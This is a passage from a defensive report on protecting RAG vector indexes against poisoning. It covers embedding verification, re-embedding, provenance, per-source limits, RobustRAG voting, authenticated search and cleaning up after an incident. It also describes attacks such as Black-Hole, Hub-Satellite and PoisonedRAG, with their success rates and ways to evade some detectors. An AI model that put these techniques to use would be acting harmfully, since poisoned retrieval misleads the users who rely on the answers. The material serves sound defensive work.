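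Each figure is the share of queries that an attacker could capture individually, not all at once. The 0.904 threshold is roughly what was needed for the check to accept nearly all honest vectors when a small model computed embeddings with 8-bit numbers on a Raspberry Pi.

Compressed indexes need wide tolerances too, because compression moves the vectors. With 8-bit storage, 2% to 15% of queries were exposed, and with product quantisation nearly all were. In a test on a compressed index of 57,638 financial documents, all 60 altered vectors passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the target queries.

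Comparing compressed codes instead of distances avoids this problem. The verifier embeds the text, compresses the result with a codebook it trusts, and requires the stored code to match. If rounding could have produced either of two neighbouring codes, the verifier accepts either one but stores the code it computed itself. In tests on three kinds of machine, this check caught all 60 altered vectors and accepted every unaltered one.

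The paper did not test the Black-Hole Attack. A narrow tolerance should catch it, because almost no documents lie near the cluster centres. The product-quantised index needed a tolerance of 38 degrees, which might miss the attack, because a vector at a cluster's centre could be within 38 degrees of the embedding of text on the cluster's subject.

A system that computes every embedding itself and discards any that a supplier sends doesn't need a tolerance for differences between the two. This takes about as much computation as checking the supplied vectors, since both require computing one embedding per entry. Comparing the supplied vectors with the computed ones before discarding them also reveals tampering.

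Someone importing a pre-embedded dataset can begin by checking a random sample. If 1% of the entries are crafted, a sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. If 0.1% are crafted, the same chance requires a sample of about 5,000. Checking the sample requires access to the model that produced the vectors.

### Re-embedding the whole collection

Li and colleagues note that re-embedding a collection with a new model removes all the crafted vectors, but they consider this too expensive to do often. For 138 million documents, it took more than ten hours on eight H200 graphics processors. They estimate that it would cost $166 with OpenAI's smaller embedding model, which many operators could afford once after an attack. Checking only the new entries would be much cheaper, and at the same speed, 1.4 million would take about six minutes.

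Re-embedding the text with the old model would be enough to replace vectors that an attacker wrote directly into the index, and the reference data and query logs would stay usable. Changing the model helps mainly against text optimised for the old one. It would help less against the Hub-Satellite documents, which also work on models the attacker did not use to craft them. Both methods leave the attacker's text in the collection, where searches can return it for queries it genuinely matches.

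### Provenance and limits on each source

A record of who supplied each entry lets an operator who finds a crafted one trace everything else from the same source, though it does not prevent the insertion. The record should identify the account that uploaded the entry, because attackers can invent plausible citations within the text, as Li and colleagues note. The signature scheme in *VectorSmuggle* also helps an investigation, because a failed check shows whether someone forged the signature, changed the vector, changed the text or used a different model. None of the seven vector stores that the paper surveyed had a provenance feature of this kind, so operators would have to add one.

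*Signed but Steerable* tests a system in which one key can add an entry, but several editors must sign to change or delete one. With version checks and a public log, the system rejected all 12 attempts to tamper with an update's structure. Someone with a valid key could still carry out an insertion attack, because it only adds entries.

The same system quarantined new text if a language model judged that it contradicted existing text. It quarantined one harmless addition and failed to handle one poisoned addition as intended. In a separate test, the model did worse than chance at spotting edits that changed a single fact, because it treated a near-copy of a passage as agreeing with the original. Quarantining entries based on their source or position would avoid this weakness, but people would then have to review the quarantined entries.

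No published study has tested per-source limits against these attacks, but the earlier findings suggest that an upload quota would weaken attacks that need many entries, such as the Black-Hole Attack. It would do little about ten documents planted around one query. Limiting how many search results can come from one account would help more in that case. If the limit is two out of ten, the attacker needs five accounts to fill the list. However, users whose best answers all come from one manual or one department would get worse results.

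### Combining passages so that a minority cannot decide the answer

Robust aggregation limits how much crafted passages can influence the answer if they are retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such system, RobustRAG. The language model answers the question once per passage, using only that passage. The system then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword and asks the model for a final answer based only on the frequent keywords.

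The guarantee is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system takes a vote. Suppose the attacker controls one of ten passages, and the other nine give seven votes for A and two for B. The attacker can add only one vote to B, so A wins whatever the crafted passage contains. If the attacker controls three passages and the remaining seven split five to two, the attacker can erase A's three-vote lead. An answer is certain to survive only if its lead among the legitimate passages exceeds the number of crafted ones.

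Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to about 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions when one passage in ten was crafted. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case. On questions about recent news, PoisonedRAG's success rate with the Mistral model fell from 80% to 15% or less. Accuracy without an attack changed little on most question-answering tests, but answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The system is poorly suited to questions that require facts from several passages, because the model reads each passage alone.

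RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are crafted, because useful legitimate passages can't outnumber them. It therefore doesn't cover the strongest attacks. The Black-Hole Attack and groups of ten documents around one query usually take most of the places in the lists they reach, and the Hub-Satellite attack filled all five places for 35.4% of queries in a collection of 500,000 documents. RobustRAG is better suited to an attacker who gets only one or two passages into each list, as when a search engine returns one malicious website.

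Newer methods also rely on a legitimate majority. *RAGSentinel* (2026) compares passages with the geometric median of the retrieved embeddings, the point with the smallest total distance to them. A few crafted passages can move this point only a limited distance, but a majority can move it anywhere. *PRA-RAG* (2026) by default tests its method with one crafted text among eight retrieved (20%, rounded down). These methods may work better when combined with a limit on results from each source, which could help keep crafted passages in the minority.

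### Proving that the server searched correctly

Authenticated search protects against a different attacker, the company that hosts the index. The data owner computes and signs a cryptographic summary of the graph's vectors and links. For each query, the host returns a proof that it followed the agreed search through that exact graph, and the user's software checks the proof against the signature. If the host stops the search early, drops a result or substitutes another, the check fails.

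In a simple version, the proof for one search of 3,072-dimensional embeddings was 77.6 megabytes, mostly because it contained every vector the search had examined. Zhou and colleagues replace these vectors with short cryptographic commitments. Compared with earlier methods, this cut data transfer time by up to 99.2% and made the whole process up to 6.6 times as fast.

The scheme assumes that the data owner is honest. If the owner has unknowingly indexed a crafted entry, the proof confirms that the search correctly returned it. This can still help an investigation, because it rules out tampering by the host and leaves the entry itself as the explanation.

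### Responding to a flagged cluster

An operator who finds a suspicious group of entries should first hide it from results and keep a copy as evidence. The operator can restore the entries if they turn out to be legitimate. If the system filters out hidden entries only after the search, they still take up places on the candidate list, so the system should use a higher ef_search while they are hidden.

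The flagged entries may be only part of the group, and half of a Hub-Satellite group is enough to keep most of the attack working. The group's members stay linked, so following links from the flagged entries should lead to other members. This will also turn up legitimate documents, so someone must check the results.

Affected queries can also help find the remaining crafted texts. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from queries that produced wrong answers. It retrieves the top results, identifies and removes the texts responsible, and repeats until the top results contain none. It has to repeat because a list of five results can reveal at most five crafted texts, and others move up when those are removed. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) argues that RAGForensics depends on a clear match in meaning between the crafted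 text and the wrong answer, which an attacker can disguise.

Upload records can show which account, import or dataset the malicious entries came from, and what else arrived with them. Until the operator closes that route, the attacker can insert replacements. If the attacker edited a legitimate page, deleting the whole page would also remove useful text. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces the harm to particular stretches of characters, so an operator can remove only those.

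Deleting entries from an HNSW index can leave legitimate ones unreachable, so the operator should check afterwards that the remaining entries can still be reached. After a large deletion, such as removing the Black-Hole Attack's vectors, rebuilding the index from the remaining entries may be simpler than repairing it.

The last step is to run the affected queries again, along with reworded versions and other questions on the same subject. Running them with exact search as well as HNSW can reveal crafted entries that the graph search missed. The operator should also check that good answers have returned, because checking only for crafted entries would not show whether the clean-up had removed relevant documents by mistake.
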